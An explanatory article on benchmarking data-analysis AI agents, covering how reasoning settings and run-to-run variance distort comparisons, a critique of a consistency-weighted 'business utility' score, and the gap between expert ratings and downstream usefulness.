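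A model's score also depends on its settings, which its name doesn't show. Many models now let users choose how much reasoning they do before answering. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large company data systems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.9 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest. It leads the next three models by only 7.7 to 10.0 points, so someone who compared Opus at low effort with the others at high effort would probably rank them wrongly. The number of model calls doesn't measure the amount of reasoning, though. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250 calls per task and Opus averaged 82, but Muse didn't score higher.

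Chance can also hide a real difference. On 20 of the *Unsatz* problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 11, 13 and 13 in three runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9, 8 and 12. Someone who saw only the third run of each would think the two were almost equal. The difference is clearer on the full set of 80 problems, where GPT-6 Astra solved 12 that Fable missed and Fable solved only two that GPT-6 Astra missed. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the two agents were equally good (p = 0.013).

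The safest comparison is between agents that one team has run with the same model, judge, goals and number of insights. Even then, the team may have spent far more time on its own agent than on setting up an older one. Readers can check for this by comparing the older agent's score with the one its developers published, if the conditions are similar.

### Whether scores predict usefulness

A manager may care less about an agent's average score than about whether it can be trusted on a given run. This was the main concern of Łabędzki and colleagues, whose agents looked for the source of bad batches in a simulated supply chain. They ran each of their 15 configurations five times under each of four conditions, for 300 runs in all. The score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of supplier–product pairs on both the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one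 of them.

The average score was only 0.356, and many configurations gave good answers in some runs and poor ones in others. To take this into account, the researchers defined

Business utility = *m* × exp(−2.25 × CV<sup>0.88</sup>)

where *m* is the mean score and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had both the best mean score, 0.87, and the best utility, 0.70. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.65 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.50, but Gemini had the higher utility (0.35 against 0.28) because it was more consistent. Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that most of these agents are not reliable enough to explore data on their own.

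Averages can hide instability, but the utility formula may penalise it too heavily. Suppose two suppliers are at fault. Agent A always names both, along with three innocent ones, so it scores 0.40 in every run and its utility is also 0.40. Agent B gets the list exactly right in three runs out of five and completely wrong in the other two. Its mean score is 0.60, but its utility is only 0.09.

Many managers would prefer B. If it has a 60% chance of being right on each run and its wrong answers all differ, the most common answer from five runs will be correct 91% of the time. Running A again would wrongly accuse the same suppliers. The numbers 2.25 and 0.88 come from psychological research on how people feel about losses, and nobody has checked whether they describe how managers value an analyst. Another limitation is that each CV comes from only five runs.

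People's ratings are not necessarily a better guide to usefulness. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared two systems that read the records of an AI agent's runs and report on what went wrong. Without knowing which system had produced which report, twelve experts rated the individual insights in one report from each, and the average scores were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. But when practitioners used reports from the two systems to improve the agent's scaffold, the agent's performance rose by 30.4 percentage points with the first system's reports and by 16.2 with the second's.

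The raters hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their averages could easily have missed a real difference. The reports were also about agents' behaviour, not business data. Still, the same method would work for data analysis. Researchers could give managers different agents' reports on the same service desk and measure which managers' decisions shortened waiting times most.

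*DataSTORM* tests its agent in a setting closer to real use. The agent and OpenAI's Deep Research both wrote reports on armed conflicts, using a database of 1.6 million events and the web. In an automatic comparison with articles by experts, DataSTORM scored 61.8% and Deep Research 51.2%. Ten people with experience of investigative reporting made 40 comparisons and preferred DataSTORM in 57.5% of them, which could be due to chance. Of seven ratings of newsworthiness, only originality showed a statistically significant difference. Some readers also found DataSTORM's reports hard to follow, which a score based on matching findings would not measure.

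Companies are selling data-analysis agents without published scores. OpenAI launched its Data agent on 10 September 2026, after building an earlier version for its own staff. *OpenAI's new data agent skips the one thing* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI compares the agent's results with those of its internal data tools but has not published an accuracy figure. Customers could learn more from a private test than from most public leaderboards by giving the agent questions that their own analysts have already answered and running each one several times.
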